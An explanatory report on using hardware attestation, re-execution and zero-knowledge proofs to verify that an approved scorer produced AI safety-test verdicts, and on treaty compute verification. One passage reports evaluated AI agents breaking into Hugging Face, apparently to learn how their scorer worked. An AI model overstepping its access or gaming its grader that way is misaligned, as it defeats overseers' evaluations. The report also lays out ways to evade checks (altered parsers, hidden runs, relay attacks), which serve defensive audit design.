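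Publishing source code helps only if the auditor knows that the measured program came from it. A developer could publish the approved parser's source, compile the altered one and announce the altered hash as the reference value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three ways to rule this out:

- **A reproducible build.** One party compiles the program and publishes the result. The others compile the same source and compare. It doesn't matter whose copy runs, because all the copies are identical.
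- **Binary analysis.** Specialists use tools to compare the compiled program with the source. This takes more judgement and suits programs that nobody can build reproducibly.
- **A program from a third party.** An outside organisation or open-source project builds the program and provides the assurance, using either of the other methods.

Every stage of the build has to be reproducible. An AI service's build often has three stages: compiling the program, packing it into a container with its libraries, and turning the container into an enclave image. A date stamp added at the last stage would change the final hash, even if the compiled program were identical. The build also has to use fixed versions of its tools and libraries, because if one auditor's compiler is slightly newer, the hashes may differ even if nobody has cheated.

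Full reproducibility is still uncommon, according to Gloria Z. Many projects instead rely on a trusted builder such as GitHub Actions, a service that compiles the code and signs a statement linking the result to its source. The auditor must then trust GitHub and the project's build instructions. This compromise seems unnecessary for a parser that searches for a letter, because the program is small enough that the test's authors, the developer and the auditor can each build it. A service that runs a large model has many more dependencies, and its owner may not want to publish all of them.

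### What security reviews found

The most useful finding from these services is that measurements can miss settings. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, and Gloria Z reports that the audit heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. The measurement has to cover feature switches, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) and start-up options, as well as the safety test's rule for unreadable responses.

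The audit suggests that even large, well-funded teams whose main promise depends on attestation can mistakenly leave such settings unmeasured. One audit cannot show how common this mistake is, but an auditor should probably look for unmeasured settings before worrying about broken hash functions.

Tinfoil's design puts a hash of its configuration file into the kernel settings, which the boot process measures. The first program to run then enforces the file's requirements. It also collects attestation reports from attached GPUs and adds the outcome to the hardware-signed report. A scoring server could use the same method by putting its rule for unreadable responses in the configuration file.

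AWS's claims have had outside review too. The company says it designed its Nitro servers so that no AWS employee can access customers' data, and it promises this in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2023 report by NCC Group, another security firm, as third-party verification of this design. Such a review can cover parts of a provider's system that no attestation report describes, such as staff procedures. It applies only to the system the reviewers examined, so after a major update the auditor needs to know whether anyone has reviewed it again.

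### Anthropic's design and what became of it

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) introduced a design paper that the company wrote with Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. The design aimed to protect the model's weights and users' data. The weights would be decrypted only inside a small trusted program called the loader. Users' data would be decrypted in the loader and on the server that first handles each request, which would encrypt the data again before passing it on.

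The loader runs on its own virtual machine. It decrypts data, passes it to the chip that runs the model and returns encrypted results. Most of the surrounding software is untrusted and can change often without affecting security. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server that enforces review by several engineers.

A keyserver decides whether the loader gets the keys. In the paper's reference design, the exchange works like this:

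1. The protected program creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation document.
2. It opens a secure connection to the keyserver and sends the document.
3. The keyserver checks the measurements and the signature.
4. If they are acceptable, the keyserver encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so only the attested program can read it.

Here the key is released only if the attestation report matches, so an altered loader cannot run the model. An altered parser can still print a score, and someone has to notice that its measurement doesn't match the approved one. An auditor could use the same approach by encrypting the test questions and releasing the key only to a server running the approved parser.

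The keyserver's list of approved measurements needs upkeep as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the list still includes a retired program with a known flaw, an attacker can start that program, exploit the flaw and obtain the keys. They add that whoever can edit the keyserver's policy can, in effect, decrypt the model. Anthropic was considering having other parties validate the trusted code and run independent keyservers. An outside auditor could do this.

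Anthropic's post mentions a possible extension similar to a trusted parser, in which the loader would run the model only if a safety classifier had signed its approval. The classifier's decision would then control what the model could do, and the loader's measurement would show that the check was in place.

The post presents this as early research. Because some AI chips lacked the necessary protections, Anthropic expected to rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. Irregular likewise says the paper covers design principles and security considerations.

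In April 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of prototyping a related technique, "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a particular set of weights. On 19 October, it reported that a prototype running on its production systems checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also now signs all its internal token traffic, meaning the text that passes between its systems, and this has caught one rare and harmless error.

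This protects the link between a model and its responses, which an auditor would also need, but it is not the 2025 design. The October update does not report deploying the loader, the keyserver or the measured boot. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company still listed, as a candidate project, a study of whether it could fully adopt confidential computing. Parts of the design may be running unannounced, but the public record shows only the prototype and the signing. Anthropic has not said that outsiders can verify those signatures.

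Two later products address customers' privacy concerns by other means. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes a service in which the logs used to detect misuse can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's keys. Automated systems scan the activity without any Anthropic employee reading it, and send any warnings to the customer. The article describes control over storage and keys but doesn't mention attestation. Whether or not it received a warning, a bank using the service would still want to know which program had checked its logs.

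In December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that companies could run Claude in their own data centres on equipment that AWS installs and manages. According to Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026), AWS says that a new version of Nitro and a feature called Zero Operator Access are designed to prevent anyone, including AWS and the model's provider, from accessing the data. But the machines are in the customer's building, so the customer has the physical access that memory attacks need. This should pose little risk to the customer, but it could expose Anthropic's model weights, which are on the machines.

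### GPU attestation and its cost

Large models run on GPUs, so a report that covers only the main processor leaves out the hardware that does most of the computation. NVIDIA's recent GPUs contain a signing key fixed at manufacture and can produce their own reports. NVIDIA's verification service checks the GPU's report and the processor's measurements against a list of known-good values. NVIDIA is one manufacturer that does supply reference values, although it also makes the GPU and runs the verifier. TEE.fail describes an attack that passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer, so a combined check does not by itself prove that the two chips are in the same machine.

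In July 2026, NVIDIA claimed that inference with these protections on reaches up to 98% of normal performance. Its engineers ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel TDX. They varied the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256, and compared the speed with the protections on and off:

| Prompt length | Smallest loss of speed | Largest loss | Average of seven tests |
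|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

The model reached 98% or more of its normal speed in only two of the 14 tests, so a buyer can probably expect closer to 96%. The published table also omits the wait before the first word of an answer, which chatbot users would notice. The engineers used software adjusted specially for protected mode, so an older installation might lose more speed.

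These are NVIDIA's figures for its own product. The nearest independent results come from academic prototypes on NVIDIA's older H100 GPU. PAL\*M reports a measured overhead of under 11% for common operations, and KNOX estimates less than 7% from other researchers' benchmarks. These results come from different models and hardware, so they can't confirm NVIDIA's number, but they make a loss of a few per cent plausible.

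NVIDIA adds that attestation is typically "a one-time startup event" and does not slow down individual requests. The speed figures therefore exclude the time needed to produce a fresh report for each verdict. A report made at start-up also would not show later changes to the software.

### From private chats to audited verdicts

Companies have commercial reasons to build these services. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that they protect users' queries from the provider and from subpoenas, and that the same protections make a model's weights harder to steal. Demand is also turning research code into products. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system on an H100, for which the researchers had to write their own protocol because no ready-made code covered the whole route from laptop to GPU. Google Cloud now offers software that uses attested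 TLS to let an app check a server's attestation before sending a prompt. An auditor should find out whether the evidence arrives during the TLS handshake, where the relay attacks work, or after it.

Privacy services, however, use attestation for a different purpose than the auditor does. The user's app checks whether the server is safe before sending a message. The report typically ties the server's software to an encryption key, as in Cohere's service. The auditor in the safety test needs to know afterwards which program produced a score, so the report has to contain the hash *d* or a key that signed the verdict. A report from a private chat service could pass the auditor's first five checks but contain nothing to compare in the sixth.

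Adding a signed verdict would be a modest change to the software, since the attested image could hold a signing key as well as an encryption key. But the systems that already tie a verdict to a report, such as those built by Schnabl and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, are prototypes. The commercial services show that companies can keep measured images up to date and have apps check them automatically. They provide much less evidence about a developer who is trying to deceive the auditor, because a company selling privacy usually wants to pass its customers' checks honestly.

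Some of the privacy services hide who is sending a request, which might be especially useful against such a developer. In those services, this keeps the company from directing a chosen user to a compromised server. If a guardrail service also hid the sender, an auditor could send requests as an ordinary user and check the reports that came back. The developer could not reserve the approved guardrail for the auditor's requests because it would not know which ones they were.

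## Proposals for audits, regulation and treaties

Other possible users of attestation cannot rely on the goodwill of a company that sells privacy. A public agency must answer complaints from people it turned down, a regulator may be dealing with a developer that needs a particular score, and a treaty partner may be dealing with a government that has its own intelligence services and chip industry.

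### A grant decision that applicants can check

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a design for an agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and the rubric secret, because applicants who knew them could write for the model instead of doing better science. The applicants want evidence that the agency followed its declared rules. The model does the job that the parser does in the safety test, since it turns text into scores on which a human panel relies. The design works like this:

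1. The agency's software hashes the application as it arrived. It then removes hidden text, comments and metadata, hashes the cleaned version and records anything that looks like an instruction to the model.
2. A trusted execution environment starts. The processor measures the program that runs the model, the model's weights, the rubric, the prompt template and any settings that affect security.
3. The model scores the cleaned application inside the protected environment.
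4. A key created there signs a bundle containing the hashes, the measurements, a timestamp and the evaluation.

A manifest lists the reference values, which are the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and runtime (the program that runs the model). The agency signs the manifest when it adopts its policy and publishes it in a transparency log, so it can't quietly change the rules later. Somebody independent of the agency, such as an audit authority or the processor manufacturer's verification service, checks the attestation report against the manifest.

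The manifest has no separate entry for the code that extracts the scores from the model's answer, so that code would have to be part of the runtime. It also lists no hash for the security settings, although the processor measures them. An auditor should ask for both the entry and the hash.

Suppose an application scores 62, the cut-off is 70, and the applicant appeals. The bundle settles some complaints and not others:

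| Complaint | Can the bundle settle it? |
|---|---|
| The agency scored a different file | Yes, by comparing the applicant's file with the first hash |
| The agency used an unapproved model or rubric | Yes, by comparing the measurements with the manifest |
| Somebody lowered the score afterwards | Yes, because the signature covers the evaluation |
| The cleaning software removed something important | Only if an auditor repeats the cleaning |
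| The agency ran the model several times and kept the lowest score | No, unless it has to log every run |
| The rubric or the model is biased | No |
| The panel ignored the model's score | No, because the panel records its decision separately |

The complaint about cleaning is serious because the cleaning software runs outside the protected environment. It keeps only the readable text and section structure, so it may well drop a chart that held the applicant's best evidence. An auditor with the original file and the same software could repeat the cleaning and compare the hashes. The applicant would need a copy of the software to do this alone.

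The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the manifest that others use to judge it. Bicakci would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations to hold the manifest.

Before anyone builds this design, the formula for the attestation report should include a hash of the key that signs the bundle. According to the text, the report certifies that key, but the formula contains only the measurements, a nonce and a timestamp. Without the hash, someone could attach a genuine report to a bundle signed with a different key. The paper gives no measurements of the architecture's speed, which Bicakci says an agency should test in its own system.

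### What audit rules ask for

Much of the existing law on advanced AI concerns training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds that trigger extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. A parser runs only after the model has answered, so these thresholds do not cover it.

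Other rules come closer to covering the parser. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an outside auditor.

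A duty to keep logs does not necessarily require proof of which program wrote them. If the altered parser leaves out the 100 unreadable responses and logs a score of 77.8%, the log will be complete but the score will still be misleading. Registering an auditor also does not give that auditor a measurement to check. An auditor who wants hardware-signed reports should therefore check whether each scheme's detailed rules require developers to supply them. If the rules do not settle the matter, the auditor can make the reports a requirement of the contract. The contract should specify the parser and settings to be measured, require a nonce from the auditor, and set out how the developer will account for every run.

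The AI system under test may attack the scorer too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. If agents replaced a scorer's program file, attestation would reveal the change the next time the server measured the file, but it would not detect agents that had only read the scorer's code and learned which answers it rewards, because the approved scorer would still be running.

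### Certificates for AI workloads

Some researchers want to use similar reports to verify treaties. Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may deploy a powerful model widely until it has passed certain safety tests. Each state needs evidence about the other's data centres, but neither will hand over its models, data or users' conversations.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI chips sign certificates about their own work. The simplest certificate would record how much computation a chip had done. A more informative one would show whether the work was training, ordinary use of a model, or something unrelated to AI. The most detailed could confirm that a developer had run particular safety evaluations, without revealing the model to the regulator. O'Gara and colleagues list ways to cheat, such as tampering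 with the chip's meters, adding irrelevant computation to disguise a workload, or splitting the workload among several data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) extends the idea to individual outputs. A certificate could record that a certain model produced a certain text from certain inputs, or it could record the result of an evaluation. Verifiers also have to check the developer's declaration, because a developer could disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless data. Identifying deliberately obscured weights is still an unsolved problem.

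A genuine certificate also says nothing about the ones the developer threw away, which is the problem of undisclosed runs on a larger scale. Baker and colleagues would start with a secure boot that nobody can switch off, so that every chip has to run the software that issues certificates. They then give four ways to detect missing ones:

- **Secure storage.** Each chip keeps a count of the certificates it has issued, in storage that only the approved software can change. If the count is 20 and the developer presents one certificate, 19 are missing.
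- **Secure memory.** The chips never lose power, so they can keep the certificates in ordinary memory. A password that the verifier supplied when the chips started would disappear if anyone had restarted them.
- **Compute accounting.** Each certificate states how much computation went into the work. The verifier adds up the certificates and compares the total with what the chips could have done.
- **Offline licensing.** A chip slows down or stops unless the verifier regularly confirms that it has received the chip's certificates.

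Accounting is well suited to large training runs. A cluster of 100 chips provides 72,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the chips were busy throughout and the certificates cover only 60,000 chip-hours, the developer has to explain the other 12,000.

Accounting for chip-hours would be of little use for catching repeated safety tests. In the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, a GPU took about eight minutes to produce 100,000 tokens, enough for 1,000 responses of 100 tokens each. Twenty secret runs of a test that size would take less than three chip-hours. Accounting accurate to 1% would not detect anything below 720 chip-hours, so an auditor who cares about undisclosed tests needs a count of the runs.

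Both methods can miss work done outside the certified system. A developer could mix unmonitored chips with monitored ones, so Baker and colleagues propose that compliant chips check one another's certificates before sharing work. Gloria Z describes a similar gap in confidential virtual machines, where the hypervisor can start a second, unmonitored virtual machine and the first one's report will remain valid. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, a hidden 1% of capacity could do 10^24 operations in roughly 100 days. That total is the strict limit in a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

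Some proposals would make the chips enforce the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run a workload only after the verifier has approved and signed it. It rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that this would take two to five years. A cruder version uses a firmware update to limit what chips can do, for example by preventing them from training a model across more than 16 GPUs. The update would need protection against reinstalling the old firmware.

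Under workload approval, a regulator could withhold its signature from a model that lacked a valid pass from the approved parser. But a state that can withhold signatures can also shut down a rival's data centres, and Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. The verifier may also need substantial access to the other side's algorithms to judge what it is approving.

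How close these proposals are to use depends on the opponent. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms that apply when a model is in use, and finds that 15 are backed by commercial technology. That readiness assumes that the model's operator cooperates and that its users have low or medium capabilities. Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

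*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names scale as the central limitation, because protected mode on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several of them. That limitation appears to be out of date for a single server, since NVIDIA's July 2026 speed tests used a server with several protected GPUs, but it may still apply to training runs that use thousands of chips.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

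Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of MIRI's technical governance programme, makes a strong case for building on trusted execution environments. These environments are already on sale, and confidential virtual machines can run ordinary software, so a treaty would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. AI companies use them to sell privacy, which gives the companies a reason to fix flaws that would also concern a treaty inspector. Firms would probably object less to letting an inspector check a system they already run than to building a new one.

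The privacy argument for attestation may matter even more. An inspector could check that every request passes through an approved safety filter without reading any of the requests. Gloria Z argues that attestation therefore removes the need for mass surveillance, which people sometimes defend as necessary for safe AI. Inspectors could also use the same checks to find out whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance.

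The objection is that these reports require trust in the company that made the chip. Suppose China receives a valid report from an American data centre. An American company designed the processor and certified its key, so China would have to believe that the US government had not obtained the company's certifying key or persuaded the company to forge a report. If the United States checked a data centre in China, it would have to worry about Chinese engineers with unlimited time to attack the hardware.

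Gloria Z accepts much of this and calls hardware auditability the biggest problem. Software can have public source code and a reproducible build, but outsiders have no comparable way to check a finished chip. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Gloria Z hopes this openness will gradually spread to the rest of the industry.

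Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of chemical impurities in its silicon. They added no components and left the layout alone, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

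Baker and colleagues are less pessimistic about inspection. They describe taking random samples of chips, stripping them layer by layer and comparing each layer with the published design. But dealing with a serious flaw might be very expensive, because hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs, about the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

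The number of known flaws is a weaker objection. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology. Gloria Z replies that complex systems always have bugs, and that years of attack and repair can build confidence. That is a fair answer for accidental bugs, which an outside researcher can find and a manufacturer wants to fix, but it doesn't address a flaw that the manufacturer planted.

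Cankaya would stop looking for a chip that both sides trust and let each side use its own. The system has four stages:

1. **Recording.** Small devices on the data centre's network cables copy the traffic and hash it. Both states receive the hashes. The data stays with the owner of the data centre.
2. **Declaring.** The owner keeps the data and lists what each stretch of traffic was, for example a reply to a certain request.
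3. **Choosing.** At some later date, the inspecting state picks hashes at random.
4. **Rerunning.** The owner supplies the matching data to a sealed room inside its own building. The room holds at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each group checks the hashes, repeats the work and tests whether it followed the rules. The result leaves the room only if all of them agree.

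Both states still have to inspect the parts that direct the data, but these are much simpler than processors. One is an optical splitter, made of glass fibres fused together, and another lets light travel in only one direction. Splitters on the outgoing line let each state see exactly what the other receives.

Rerunning a large model takes fast hardware that neither state may be able to make for itself. Cankaya proposes pairing this hardware with a small, simple computer that the state does trust. The small computer sends the fast one the inputs but withholds the output that the data centre's owner claimed, so that a sabotaged machine can't copy it. The small computer then compares the fast one's output with the claimed one.

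A parser that searches for a letter doesn't need the fast hardware. Each side could write or compile its own copy, run it on its own small computer in the sealed room, and compare the scores. Developers of prototypes have had to work hard to protect the model and its GPU. If a treaty only requires checking the verdict, most of that work is unnecessary, provided the recorded responses came from the approved model.

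The system needs guards, cameras and inspections at every data centre, and it must stop the owner from sending data around the recording devices by radio or through the power lines. Some parts do not exist yet, including a device with fixed circuitry that removes hidden signals from network traffic. A random memory error can look like an attempt to cheat, and a cheat can blame a memory error, so the two states would need an agreed procedure for telling these apart. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

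The dispute matters less for an ordinary audit. A regulator in Europe or the United States that already relies on Intel or AMD processors has little reason to reject those processors' signatures on a developer's score, as long as the server is out of the developer's reach. For treaties between rival states, Cankaya's case against shared chips is more convincing than the hope that chip-making will become transparent in time. Nobody will know whether the alternative works until somebody builds it and others try to defeat it.

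### Re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs

Re-execution means running the approved parser again on the same responses. The sealed room makes this possible even when the developer cannot hand over the responses, because only the verdict has to leave the room. According to Baker and colleagues, a rerun has to establish that the declared work produces the claimed result, and that it is infeasible to come up with the declaration without having done the work.

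For the safety test, the second condition means that the developer must not be able to invent the responses or submit only the best of several sets. Cankaya's recording devices would help prevent this, because they hash the traffic as the model produces it. If the model answered the questions 20 times on monitored machines, the hashes would cover all 20 sets, and an inspector who examined enough of the traffic could find the 19 that the developer left out.

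Nobody needs to rerun everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

Suppose a guardrail has returned 100 million verdicts, of which 1% are false. Checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false verdict, and the same would be true if there were only 100,000 verdicts. Such checks strongly deter routine cheating. A developer that would gain $10 million from cheating and lose $100 million if caught has no reason to try once the chance of detection exceeds 10%. However, sampling is poor at finding rare events. If only one verdict in a million were false, 300 checks would find a false one about 0.03% of the time, and by then the AI system would already have taken the action being judged.

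Rerunning a language model may not give the same answer, because GPUs round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the developer records the type of hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as a single whole number. An auditor who wants to rerun a parser that uses a language model as a judge should insist on the same records.

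A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the sealed room, and no chip manufacturer would have to vouch for anything. It is a mathematical proof that a certain computation on hidden data gave a certain result, and anyone can check it without seeing the data. In the safety test, the developer could publish a hash of the responses and then prove that the approved parser scores them at 70%.

Proofs for large models are slow to produce. Cankaya gives figures for two systems from 2024. One took about an hour to produce a proof for a model with 81 million parameters, using 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. The other, designed for language models, took 803 seconds on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

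If each question and response in the safety test fitted into 2,048 tokens, and one pass were enough to check a response, the second system would take about nine days to prove all 1,000 responses. A random sample of 300 would take less than three days. That is slow but might be acceptable for a yearly audit of a small model. Most leading models are far larger. Bicakci judges that the method requires too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, and Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

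Proof systems also calculate with whole numbers, while GPUs use rounded fractions, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the original. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this raised a standard measure of prediction error only from 6.520 to 6.528. But even a difference this small can change a word in a response, which might change the letter that the parser finds.

The three methods compare as follows:

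| | Attestation | Re-execution | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must trust | The chip manufacturer, its keys, and whoever guards the server | The auditor's own computer, and the records it receives | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
| Cost | 1% to 7.5% of speed in NVIDIA's 2026 tests | One extra run for each record checked | 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model |
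| Maturity | On sale, but open to physical attack | Simple for a small parser; still a design for use between rival states | Research systems for language models |
| Can it confirm the program before an action goes ahead? | Yes | Only by running a second parser for every action | Not for a large model at these speeds |

For the safety test, the auditor should rerun the parser wherever possible. Attestation is better for a guardrail, which has to act in real time. Random reruns afterwards could detect forged attestation reports. Zero-knowledge proofs may become practical for small parsers first. Searching 1,000 responses for a letter takes far less arithmetic than a single pass of a large model, so a proof of the search alone should take much less computation.
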